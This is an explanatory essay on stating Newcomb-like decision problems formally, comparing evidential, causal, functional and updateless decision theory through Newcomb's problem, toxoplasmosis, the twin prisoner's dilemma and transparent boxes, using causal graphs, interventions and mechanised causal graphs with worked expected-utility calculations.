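# Stating Newcomb-like decision problems formally: causal graphs, programs and provability logic

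## What a precise statement of a decision problem must settle

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Its main schools agree about most ordinary choices but disagree about a small family of puzzles in which the agent's choice is correlated with, but does not cause, some fact that affects its payoff. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) writes this condition as P(s | a) ≠ P(s), where a does not cause s. This means that learning that the agent took act a changes the probability of some state s. The oldest of these puzzles is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Similar problems are called "Newcomb-like".

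Writers usually present these puzzles as stories, which leave out details. Two readers can fill the same gap differently, compute different answers, and mistake the result for a disagreement about rationality. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often leave key concepts vague or undefined. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the two rival answers to Newcomb's problem to different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction depend on each other. An exact statement does not always end the dispute, but it does mean that both sides are disagreeing about the same problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists thirteen conditions that a Newcomb problem must meet, and the two leading theories still disagree when all thirteen hold.

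### Three stories

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

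| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite takes the place of Newcomb's predictor. The parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. The agent must decide whether to pet a kitten, which does not cause infection. In Everitt and colleagues' version, illness lowers utility by 10 units and petting raises it by 1. Half of all people carry the parasite, and 80% of carriers pet the kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. In an older version, the smoking lesion, a hidden lesion causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, prefers the parasite version because readers know that smoking does cause cancer, which interferes with their intuitions.

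The third story is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two players, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other is an identical deterministic agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give one player these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

### The theories and their verdicts

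An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent does the act. All the theories below recommend maximising expected utility, but they differ on what "if the agent does the act" means.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on doing that act. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The box's contents are already settled, so the choice cannot affect them. If q is the probability that the million is in the box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000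 more for any q, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that a good predictor has a working model of that procedure, so its prediction changes with the output, and the agent takes one box. A parasite contains no such model, so the agent treats infection as equally likely whether or not it pets the kitten, and therefore pets it.

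| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) | Both boxes (ahead by $1,000) | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) |
| Toxoplasmosis | Do not pet (−2 against −7) | Pet (−4 against −5) | Pet (−4 against −5) |
| Exact copy | Cooperate (2 against 1) | Defect (2p + 1 against 2p, where p is the chance that the copy cooperates) | Cooperate (2 against 1) |

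Updateless decision theory (UDT) selects the policy that looks best before the agent observes anything. A policy, or decision rule, maps each possible observation to an action. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so a policy amounts to a single act, and UDT selects one-boxing.

### The gap in Savage's framework

Leonard Savage's theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty, so it seems a natural way to formalise these stories. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent picks the act a that maximises Σ P_a(e) · u(e), where u(e) is the utility of outcome e and P_a(e) is the probability of e for act a. The modeller must supply P_a, which causes no trouble for a chess program because the program affects the game only through its moves.

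In Newcomb's problem, an evidential theorist assigns probability 0.99 to the million for the act of one-boxing, and a causal theorist assigns q. For petting the kitten, they assign infection probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Savage's theory cannot properly state either problem. It can reproduce both evidential and causal decision theory, but someone must first decide whether P_a comes from conditioning on the act or from intervening to set it. The two theories disagree about exactly this choice, and it is made outside the formalism.

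Listing states of the world and giving each a single probability, the same for every act, does not make a decision problem precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. His mistake is to assume that studying has no effect on whether he passes. In Newcomb's problem, it is harder to say whether the states are independent of the acts. If the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing wins by $1,000 in each. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, by $979,000. Nozick reported in Scientific American (1974) that many readers had attacked the first argument for assuming that the states are probabilistically independent of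 the acts, which full and empty are not. A causal theorist answers that only causal independence matters, so the dispute remains unresolved.

Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* describes Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT as an improvement on Savage's theory because it covers states whose probabilities depend on the act. Jeffrey's version gives the modeller a definite P_a, but what P_a should be is disputed, and this is EDT's answer.

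### What the modeller has to choose

A precise statement must specify whether the predictor responds to the act, to the agent's decision rule, or to the code that computes the rule. The difference matters when an agent randomises. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the predictor responds to the rule. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which equals p when α = 1. So if an agent flips a fair coin, a "perfect" predictor whose own draw is independent of the coin forecasts the act correctly only half the time. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, which makes the payoff depend on how the agent decides as well as on what it does. Neal considers this clause poorly motivated and compares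 it to a penalty for using logarithms while deliberating. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* instead suggests a predictor that can foresee coin flips.

A precise statement must specify what changes in the model, and what stays fixed, when the agent considers acting differently. CDT changes one physical act. Against an exact copy, it holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own. The expected value of defecting is then 2p + 1, where p is the probability that the copy cooperates. This value gives weight to a payoff of 3 that two identical deterministic players can never reach. FDT changes the output of the shared procedure, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible. UDT changes the whole policy.

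*What does the agent believe about itself?* An agent that is certain it will two-box gives one-boxing probability zero, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every act a positive probability. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, the philosopher Isaac Levi goes further and claims that an agent still deliberating cannot be certain which option it will take. A small positive probability can also cause problems. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best act only if cosmic rays had hit it. Conditional on taking that act, it should believe that it has been damaged and will have to pay for a reset, which makes the best act look bad.

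Other kinds of knowledge can remove the conflict between EDT and CDT. Neal discusses a game-show version in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is one, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking the $1,000. For the theories to conflict in the standard way, Neal requires that nothing the agent knows about itself should change the probability that the forecast is correct, given its choice. Sjölander proposes to resolve the wider confusion by adding the agent's model to the formalism as a variable separate from the true frequencies in the population. This separation is especially important in the toxoplasmosis story, because people who choose by a decision theory may not show the correlation that the story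 reports.

A precise statement must settle what counts as the same agent. An exact copy is the easy case. Yudkowsky and Soares require only that two systems compute the same function, as two calculators of different design do when both add correctly. Altair imagines a Mayan device and a Chinese abacus that multiply the same two large numbers, with no contact between the civilisations. A model with no variable for the shared product treats the two answers as independent, so it assigns a 50% chance to a given digit being odd on one device and even on the other. But if one device has a faulty carry mechanism, it computes a different function, and the modeller has to say how much difference is too much. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can tolerate some difference. If the opponent makes the same move as the agent with probability r, and the agent takes this into account, cooperating has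 an expected value of 2r and defecting 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better when r exceeds 0.75.

A precise statement must also settle whether the predictor simulates the agent. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind the agent could not then tell whether it was the original or the simulation. The simulated choice causes the box to be full or empty, so under this description CDT recommends taking one box, with no change to the theory or the payoffs.

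### What "99% accurate" means

Accuracy can mean the chance of a correct forecast given the choice, or the chance of the corresponding choice given the forecast. Suppose that 90% of people one-box and that the predictor forecasts 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers correctly. Among 1,000 people:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 891 | 9 | 900 |
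| Take both boxes | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 892 | 108 | 1,000 |

A forecast of two-boxing is right in 99 cases out of 108, or about 92% of the time, while a forecast of one-boxing is right 99.9% of the time. The predictor is equally skilled in both cases. The rates differ because one-boxers are so common that the 1% of them the predictor misjudges make up a noticeable share of the small group it expects to two-box.

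EDT evaluates an act using the chance that the box is full given that act, so it needs the predictor's accuracy given the choice. Everitt and colleagues instead specify the chance of each act given the contents of the box. The two figures are equal in their version because they also assume that the box is full half the time. If that prior rises to 90% and nothing else changes, a two-boxer finds the million 8.3% of the time instead of 1%, and EDT's value for two-boxing rises from $11,000 to about $84,000. EDT still prefers one-boxing by a wide margin, since with these payoffs it does so whenever accuracy given the choice is above 50.05%. With a prize only ten times the sure sum, the threshold is 55%.

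A third reading can reverse EDT's verdict. "Right 99% of the time" sounds like an overall record, and Neal notes that Levi read it that way in 1975. If 99% of people one-box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, it is right 99% of the time without any skill. Every two-boxer then receives $1,001,000, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Neal's convention avoids this by fixing the predictor's accuracy given each choice and making it equal for one-boxers and two-boxers. A real predictor would not achieve that equality automatically. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. Forecasting the majority choice in each group correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To equalise the two rates, the predictor has to randomise some of its forecasts, and the highest accuracy it can then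 achieve for both is 77%.

### What each formal method makes explicit

A causal graph has an arrow for each direct influence, so drawing one settles what the act can affect and what affects the act. A separate node for the decision rule lets the modeller specify that the predictor reads the rule and not the act. Writing the problem as a game settles who moves when and what each player knows at that point. If the agent acts repeatedly, the model must also specify what the agent has observed before each choice, whether it evaluates its next act or its whole policy, and, if it learns, how its past results affect its beliefs. A world program computes the payoff by calling the agent's program, and the agent's choice enters the computation at every call, including any made by a predictor or a copy. In provability logic, the question of what would happen if the agent acted differently becomes the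 precise question of which outcomes the agent can prove follow from each act.

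## Drawing the problem as a causal graph

A modeller can turn a decision story into a causal graph in four steps:

1. Name the variables. A one-shot problem needs at least an act, an outcome and a hidden state, which is a fact that the agent cannot see and that may influence both its act and its payoff.
2. Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly influences. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point.
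3. For each variable, write down its probabilities given the values of its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it.
4. Compute the expected utility of each act, by conditioning on the act for EDT or by intervening on it for CDT.

EDT and CDT differ only at step 4, but what the modeller does in steps 1 and 2 can change CDT's verdict.

### Bayesian networks and the do-operator

The probabilities from step 3 fix the probability of every combination of values. If pa_i stands for the values of the parents of x_i, then

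P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1 | pa_1) × … × P(x_n | pa_n).

A Bayesian network is a loop-free graph together with a joint distribution that factorises in this way. Its arrows need not represent causes. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) note in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* that an arrow from X to Y fits observational data as well as an arrow from Y to X. A falling barometer and a storm are evidence for each other, but forcing the needle down does not cause a storm.

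In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow represents a direct causal influence. The network therefore also gives the probabilities that would hold if someone set a variable from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(x_j = b). To carry out the intervention, delete the arrows into x_j, drop the factor P(x_j | pa_j), and put x_j = b wherever x_j appears as a parent:

P(all other variables | do(x_j = b)) = the product of P(x_i | pa_i) over every i except j.

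The intervention do(x_j = b) may change the probabilities of variables downstream of x_j, but not of those upstream. Vassend (2022) warns in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that the vertical bar before do(x_j = b) is misleading. It looks like conditioning, but do(x_j = b) is not an event in the original distribution. The expression denotes a probability in a new distribution, which the modeller makes by altering the original.

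Sjölander argues that a causal diagram is only a heuristic until it is specified further, and he uses structural equations to specify it. If a lesion G influences smoking A, he writes A := f(G, ε), where ε stands for everything else that affects smoking. An arrow from G to A means that G appears in A's equation. To intervene on A, the modeller deletes that equation and replaces A with a constant in the other equations. For one-shot problems, the probabilities of a causal Bayesian network are enough.

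Everitt and colleagues use the same three-node graph for every one-shot problem. The hidden state s has arrows to the act a and the outcome e, and the act has an arrow to the outcome, so P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a). The theories then compute the probability of an outcome as follows:

- EDT: P(e | a) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) P(s | a)
- CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) P(s)

The formulas differ only in the probability they assign to the hidden state, which is P(s | a) in EDT and P(s) in CDT. If the act has no arrows into it, these probabilities are equal and the theories agree.

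### Why Newcomb's problem needs a common cause

The choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem are correlated, so the graph needs a path between them. An arrow from choice to prediction gives the right probabilities, but it is not causal because the predictor acts first. An arrow from prediction to choice also fails because, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, changing the prediction would not change the choice. They add a third variable, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, with arrows to both the choice and the prediction.

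Without this step, CDT can give the wrong answer by its own standards. If the modeller keeps the arrow from choice to prediction, intervening on the choice also changes the prediction, because an intervention removes only the arrows into the choice. The calculation then favours taking one box, although nobody believes that the choice causes the prediction. Wolpert and Benford treat rival ways of connecting choice and prediction as incompatible Bayes nets, each describing a different game.

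These graphs resemble influence diagrams, a standard tool of decision analysis, and MacDermott and colleagues use the same square nodes for decisions and diamond nodes for utilities. But an influence diagram gives the decision no probability distribution, which suits a decision-maker outside the system. In a Newcomb-like problem, the modeller needs that distribution, P(a | s), to work out what the act reveals about the hidden state.

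### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Everitt and colleagues take the contents of the opaque box as the hidden state. Their even prior and an error rate of 1% give this joint distribution:

| | One box | Both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box full | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Box empty | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 |

Their graph has an arrow from the contents to the act, which is not strictly causal, since the agent cannot see the contents. This simplification doesn't affect the calculation, because CDT's intervention removes that arrow anyway. A model with an explicit predisposition gives the same values if half of all agents are predisposed to each act, every agent acts on their predisposition, and the predictor misreads 1% of them.

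EDT conditions on an act by using only that act's column. The box is full with probability 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99 among one-boxers and 0.01 among two-boxers, so the expected values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

CDT drops the factor P(a | s) and uses the totals on the right, so the box is full with probability 0.5 for either act:

- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
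- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

Everitt and colleagues misprint the last figure as 500,500, but their later tables have the correct 501,000.

EDT's accuracy threshold of 50.05% follows from the same kind of calculation. Let r be the predictor's accuracy given either choice. EDT prefers one box when

r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so the condition is 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005. At 50.05% accuracy, both acts are worth $500,500. Everitt and colleagues state the same threshold as an error rate below 49.95%, although they call the symbol for this rate the predictor's "accuracy". They infer that Newcomb-like problems may be fairly common when the stakes are high, since spouses, employers and parents predict people's behaviour somewhat better than chance.

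### Toxoplasmosis in numbers

In the toxoplasmosis problem, the hidden state is infection, and the arrow from infection to the act is causal. Applying Bayes' rule to the infection and petting rates in the story gives an infection probability of 0.8 for an agent that pets and 0.2 for one that does not.

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Do not pet | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

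Everitt and colleagues regard one-boxing and petting as the winning acts, but neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends both. FDT does, but the three-node graph lacks the information FDT needs, because a parasite and a predictor occupy the same place in it. Distinguishing them requires a fourth node that represents the agent's decision rule.

EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent observes. Suppose infection affects petting only through a fondness for cats, and the agent can feel whether it has that fondness. Given that it feels the fondness, the agent is infected with probability 0.8 whether or not it pets, so petting is worth −7 and abstaining −8. Without the fondness, the values are −1 and −2. EDT now recommends petting in both cases. This is the "tickle defence" of EDT, which Vassend attributes to Eells. Leaving out something the agent can feel may therefore make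 the theories conflict in the model when they agree in the story.

### How the choice of hidden state changes CDT's verdict

Two models can match on every probability that an observer could measure, yet CDT can give different verdicts in them. Everitt and colleagues build such a pair by taking either problem above and replacing its hidden states with a single state that has probability 1, while keeping the probability of each act and of each outcome given each act. In the new model of Newcomb's problem, one-boxers still find the million 99% of the time, but chance determines the outcome after the agent acts, with odds that depend on the act.

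EDT uses only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, so its values stay the same. CDT uses the probability of the hidden state, and with only one state there is nothing for P(s) and P(s | a) to disagree about. CDT's values therefore become EDT's:

| | Several hidden states | One hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, EDT: one box / both | 990,000 / 11,000 | 990,000 / 11,000 |
| Newcomb, CDT: one box / both | 500,000 / 501,000 | 990,000 / 11,000 |
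| Toxoplasmosis, EDT: pet / do not | −7 / −2 | −7 / −2 |
| Toxoplasmosis, CDT: pet / do not | −4 / −5 | −7 / −2 |

An experiment could show which model is right, but a record of past players could not, however long it was. MacDermott and colleagues note that EDT requires only observations of similar agents, whereas CDT requires something like a randomised trial. In such a trial, an outsider assigns the acts and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. Agents assigned to take one box would find the million half the time if the first model is right and 99% of the time if the second is.

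Everitt and colleagues leave open the general question of how a modeller should divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. Later authors have offered two usable rules. One, from Sjölander, is to include every common cause of any two variables in the model. The single-state version of toxoplasmosis breaks this rule because it has no variable for the parasite, which influences both petting and illness. The single-state version of Newcomb's problem also breaks it, by leaving out the predisposition.

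The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's rule depends on what is already settled when the agent chooses. His *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017) starts from the older versions of CDT by David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The agent lists "dependency hypotheses" about how outcomes depend on its acts, computes each act's value under each hypothesis, and averages those values using its current credence in the hypotheses. The contents of the box are no longer a matter of chance by the time of the choice, so "full" and "empty" belong in separate hypotheses. With even credence the values are again $500,000 and $501,000. The credences must not be conditional on the act. Neal quotes Lewis as calling this essential, and uses the point to explain how a prediction can depend on a choice probabilistically but not causally.

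Both rules exclude the single-state models, and the two stories contain enough detail to apply them. Neither rule gives an answer from the probabilities alone, so a problem stated only as a table of frequencies does not determine what CDT recommends.

A modeller may also be unsure which graph is correct. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues adapt Savage's theory to this case: a rational agent computes P(e | do(a)) in each candidate model and averages the results, weighting each by its credence in that model. In Newcomb's problem, let w be the agent's credence in the single-state model, in which the act affects the contents. One-boxing gains $979,000 if that model is right and loses $1,000 if it is wrong, so the average favours one-boxing when 979,000w > 1,000(1 − w), or when w exceeds about 0.1%. A causal theorist who two-boxes therefore has to be at least about 99.9% confident that the choice cannot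 affect the contents.

### Whether a deliberate choice is an intervention

Pearl regards the do-operator as the right account of action in general. *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl 2021) lists absurd advice that follows from conditioning on acts, such as staying away from the doctor to lower the probability of being seriously ill, or tampering with barometers to make storms less likely. Pearl concludes that structural causal models have settled the debate. They do settle how to compute the effect of an intervention, but not whether an agent facing a good predictor should think of its own choice as an intervention, which the older literature had already identified as the point in dispute.

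Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the quarrel between the two schools is misplaced. In their view, both schools can maximise conditional expected utility, but one conditions on an event E and the other on an action I that brings E about. In a graph, I is an extra node with an arrow into the act and no incoming arrows. Under the standard assumptions of causal modelling, I is independent of everything it does not affect, including the contents of the box. Conditioning on "the agent intervenes to take one box" therefore leaves the probability of the million at 0.5, while conditioning on "the agent takes one box" raises it to 0.99. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015), Hitchcock extended the approach to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers.

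The obvious objection is that the agent has no reason to believe it is intervening. Stern explains in *The Chances of Choices* that an agent who sees its choice as an intervention must also believe the predictor cannot foresee it. But the agent knows that the predictor reliably foresees such choices, and nothing suggests that this agent is an exception.

Stern replies for the interventionist that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the model, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. An agent facing Newcomb's predictor should admit that it is probably not making a genuine choice, but decide only for the case in which it is. On this view, the two schools disagree about what a choice is rather than how to evaluate one.

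This reply has serious drawbacks. Schwarz considers a case in which the agent's disposition fully determines the act, and the predictor errs only by misreading that disposition. No intervention is then possible, but the agent still has to decide, as a robot running a fixed program does. He also imagines random electrical fluctuations in the muscles that sometimes override the disposition. These would count as interventions in the technical sense, even though the agent doesn't control them.

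A more modest defence is that deliberation can make an agent unlike the people in the data. Pearl (2010), in *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, imagines a study in which every student who chose between schools A and B failed the exam, while half of those whom the researchers assigned to a school at random passed. So students inclined towards A would have passed at B, and vice versa. A student who reads this and switches from A to B seems to join the B-choosers, who all failed. Pearl answers that a student who takes the data seriously is no longer comparable with the students in the study, so the study's results need not apply to that student.

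This defence works for the toxoplasmosis problem but not for Newcomb's problem as Neal specifies it, because his participants must include people inclined to think carefully, and the predictor must be accurate for the agent who is deliberating. The online essay *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* suggests checking the model's probabilities by asking what odds the agent would accept after acting but before learning the hidden state. If someone who has gone to the doctor would not bet on being ill at the stated probability while still in the waiting room, that probability is not what the person believes, and the model needs different numbers.

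Glymour and Meek's proposal also has a technical flaw, which Schwarz illustrates by developing an earlier argument by Stern. Suppose an agent divides its credence evenly between two hypotheses. Under the first, an intervention I and an outcome O each have probability 0.9, and under the second, each has probability 0.1. I and O are independent under both hypotheses. But learning that I has occurred raises the agent's credence in the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and so raises its credence in O from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that conditions on its own interventions can therefore act on a correlation that it knows is not causal.

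Stern's repair requires a genuine choice to have the same chance on every hypothesis. Making the choice is then no evidence for any of them, and the credence in O stays at 0.5. Schwarz prefers to average over the hypotheses, weighting each by its current credence, as Lewis and Skyrms did. This yields two-boxing in Newcomb's problem without interventions, so he considers the do-operator redundant in decision theory.

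## Adding the agent's decision rule to the graph

With a node for the agent's decision rule, a graph can distinguish a predictor from a parasite, which the three-node graph cannot do. MacDermott and colleagues add this node using mechanised causal graphs, a tool from the causal study of games, and use it to define six decision theories.

### Giving every variable a mechanism

A mechanised causal graph has an object level and a mechanism level. The object level contains the usual variables, such as the act, the forecast and the payoff. Each of these has one extra parent, its mechanism, whose value sets the variable's probabilities given its object-level parents. The act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. For a variable that nobody chooses, the mechanism is the probability table that the modeller would otherwise treat as fixed.

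In Newcomb's problem, let A be the act, F the forecast, U the payoff, R the decision rule and M the mechanism of the forecast. The payoff's mechanism makes no difference here, so the graph omits it. The arrows are:

- R → A, because the rule determines the act.
- R → M → F, because the predictor's forecasting depends on the rule. If the rule is to take one box, M gives a forecast of one-boxing probability 0.99. If the rule is to take both, M gives it 0.01.
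- A → U and F → U, because the payoff depends on the act and on the contents of the box.

The rule is now a common cause of the act and the forecast, so the graph no longer needs the "predisposition" node, which was added for one story. Every act in a mechanised graph already has a rule, so the modeller only has to determine which other mechanisms depend on it.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) suggests a practical test, which is to ask what the agent would commit to in advance if she could. A causal decision theorist would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would see no point in committing to leave the kitten alone, because that would not make infection less likely. So the graph needs an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the predictor's mechanism, but none from the rule to the parasite.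 Yudkowsky presents this as a structural difference between two kinds of problem that many two-boxers regard as the same.

MacDermott and colleagues consider only deterministic decision rules. They model an agent that flips a coin as one that observes the result before acting, so the modeller must specify whether the predictor can foresee that result too.

In other uses of these graphs, the arrows between mechanisms run the opposite way. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) draws arrows into the decision rules, because players choose their rules based on the game's probabilities and each other's rules. These arrows can form loops among the mechanisms, even though the object-level graph has none.

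Sjölander adds a different node, for the decision theory that the agent follows. He measures a theory's performance by imagining an intervention that imposes it on a whole population. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether the new node influences the forecast. If it does, imposing EDT yields an average of $990,000 and imposing CDT yields $11,000. If the forecast instead depends on some trait that the intervention doesn't change, the CDT population averages $1,000 more than the EDT population.

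### Six ways to calculate expected utility

MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by two choices. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in an ordinary causal graph, or intervenes in a "logical-causal" graph, whose arrows also represent what follows from the output of a computation. The second is whether the agent evaluates acts in the light of what it has observed ("updateful") or evaluates whole rules without using its observations ("updateless"). If O = o is the observation, the six quantities to maximise are:

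- EDT: E[U | A = a, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o], in a causal graph
- Updateful FDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o], in a logical-causal graph
- Updateless EDT: E[U | R = r]
- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(R = r)], in a causal graph
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)], in a logical-causal graph

In the ordinary Newcomb graph, conditioning on one-boxing changes the probability of the rule R, which in turn changes the probabilities of the forecast and the payoff. The intervention do(A = a) cuts the arrow from R to the act A, so the act carries no information about the forecast. The intervention do(R = r) leaves that arrow in place and changes both the act and the forecast.

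| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The table has only four distinct patterns of verdicts. EDT gives the same verdicts as updateful FDT, and updateless EDT gives the same ones as FDT, so distinguishing the theories in each pair requires other problems.

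### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the transparent version, the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses, which adds an arrow from F to A in the graph. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

An agent that sees a full box and conditions on what it sees compares a sure $1,001,000 with a sure $1,000,000. EDT therefore agrees with CDT, because once the agent knows the forecast, its act provides no further evidence about it. An updateless agent compares rules instead. With a predictor that is 99% accurate about the response to a full box, the four possible rules have these values:

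| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |

The best rule is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Agents that follow EDT or CDT use the last rule, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. (MacDermott and colleagues give the right total but print $1,000,000 in the second term, which would give $10,990.) The best rule beats the last one as long as the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

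Updateless CDT also takes one box in an ordinary causal graph, so one-boxing here does not require an unusual idea of causation. But the agent has to both evaluate rules and stop conditioning on what it sees. If it evaluates rules but still conditions on the full box, any rule that takes both boxes is again worth $1,001,000 and wins. If it doesn't condition on what it sees but still intervenes on the act, the forecast stays fixed and two-boxing wins by $1,000.

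Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same figures by a slightly different method. Their graph has one node for the output of the agent's decision procedure on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. Seeing the full box determines which node the agent intervenes on, but does not raise the probability of a full box to 1. If q is the probability that the agent takes both boxes on seeing an empty one, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,000 + $10q and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q. At q = 1, these equal the two totals above.

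Leaving $1,000 in plain sight strikes many people as irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if she judges, with 99% accuracy, that he will pay her $1,000 when they reach the city. Arriving safely corresponds to finding the box full, yet many people who would take both boxes would pay the driver. This shows that intuitions about such cases are unstable, though a passenger may also feel that he owes the driver a moral debt, which nobody owes to a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument from the value of information that does not rely on such feelings. An EDT agent expects $990,000 when the box is opaque and $11,000 when it is transparent, so if it learns of the game beforehand, it should pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold.

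### When the agent can falsify the forecast

Some versions of the transparent problem are inconsistent. Suppose the predictor forecasts the act itself, fills the box if and only if it forecasts one-boxing, and shows the agent the result. An agent can then adopt the rule "take one box if the million is missing, and both if it is there". Any forecast the predictor makes about this agent will be wrong, so we cannot also assume that the predictor is 99% accurate about every agent.

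The graph for this version has a loop. The forecast influences the act, because the agent sees it, and the forecast also depends on the act. Reading the arrows as mere correlations does not remove the problem, because the story requires the box to be full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box, but this agent takes one box only when the box is empty.

MacDermott and colleagues attribute one repair, forbidding such rules, to Meacham. Their own repair is to let the forecast depend on the rule but never on the act. The arrows then run from R to M to F to A, with another arrow from R to A, so the graph has no loop. The modeller can combine any probabilities for the forecast given the rule with any probabilities for the act given the forecast.

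The third rule in the table above causes trouble. The predictor usually forecasts that an agent following this rule would take both boxes on finding the million, so it leaves the box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast was still correct, because it was about what the agent would do if the box were full.

This repair makes the predictor's accuracy harder to observe. Whenever the predictor expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, so nobody sees what the agent would have done with a full box. A record of past acts therefore cannot establish the 99% figure without further evidence about the agents' rules.

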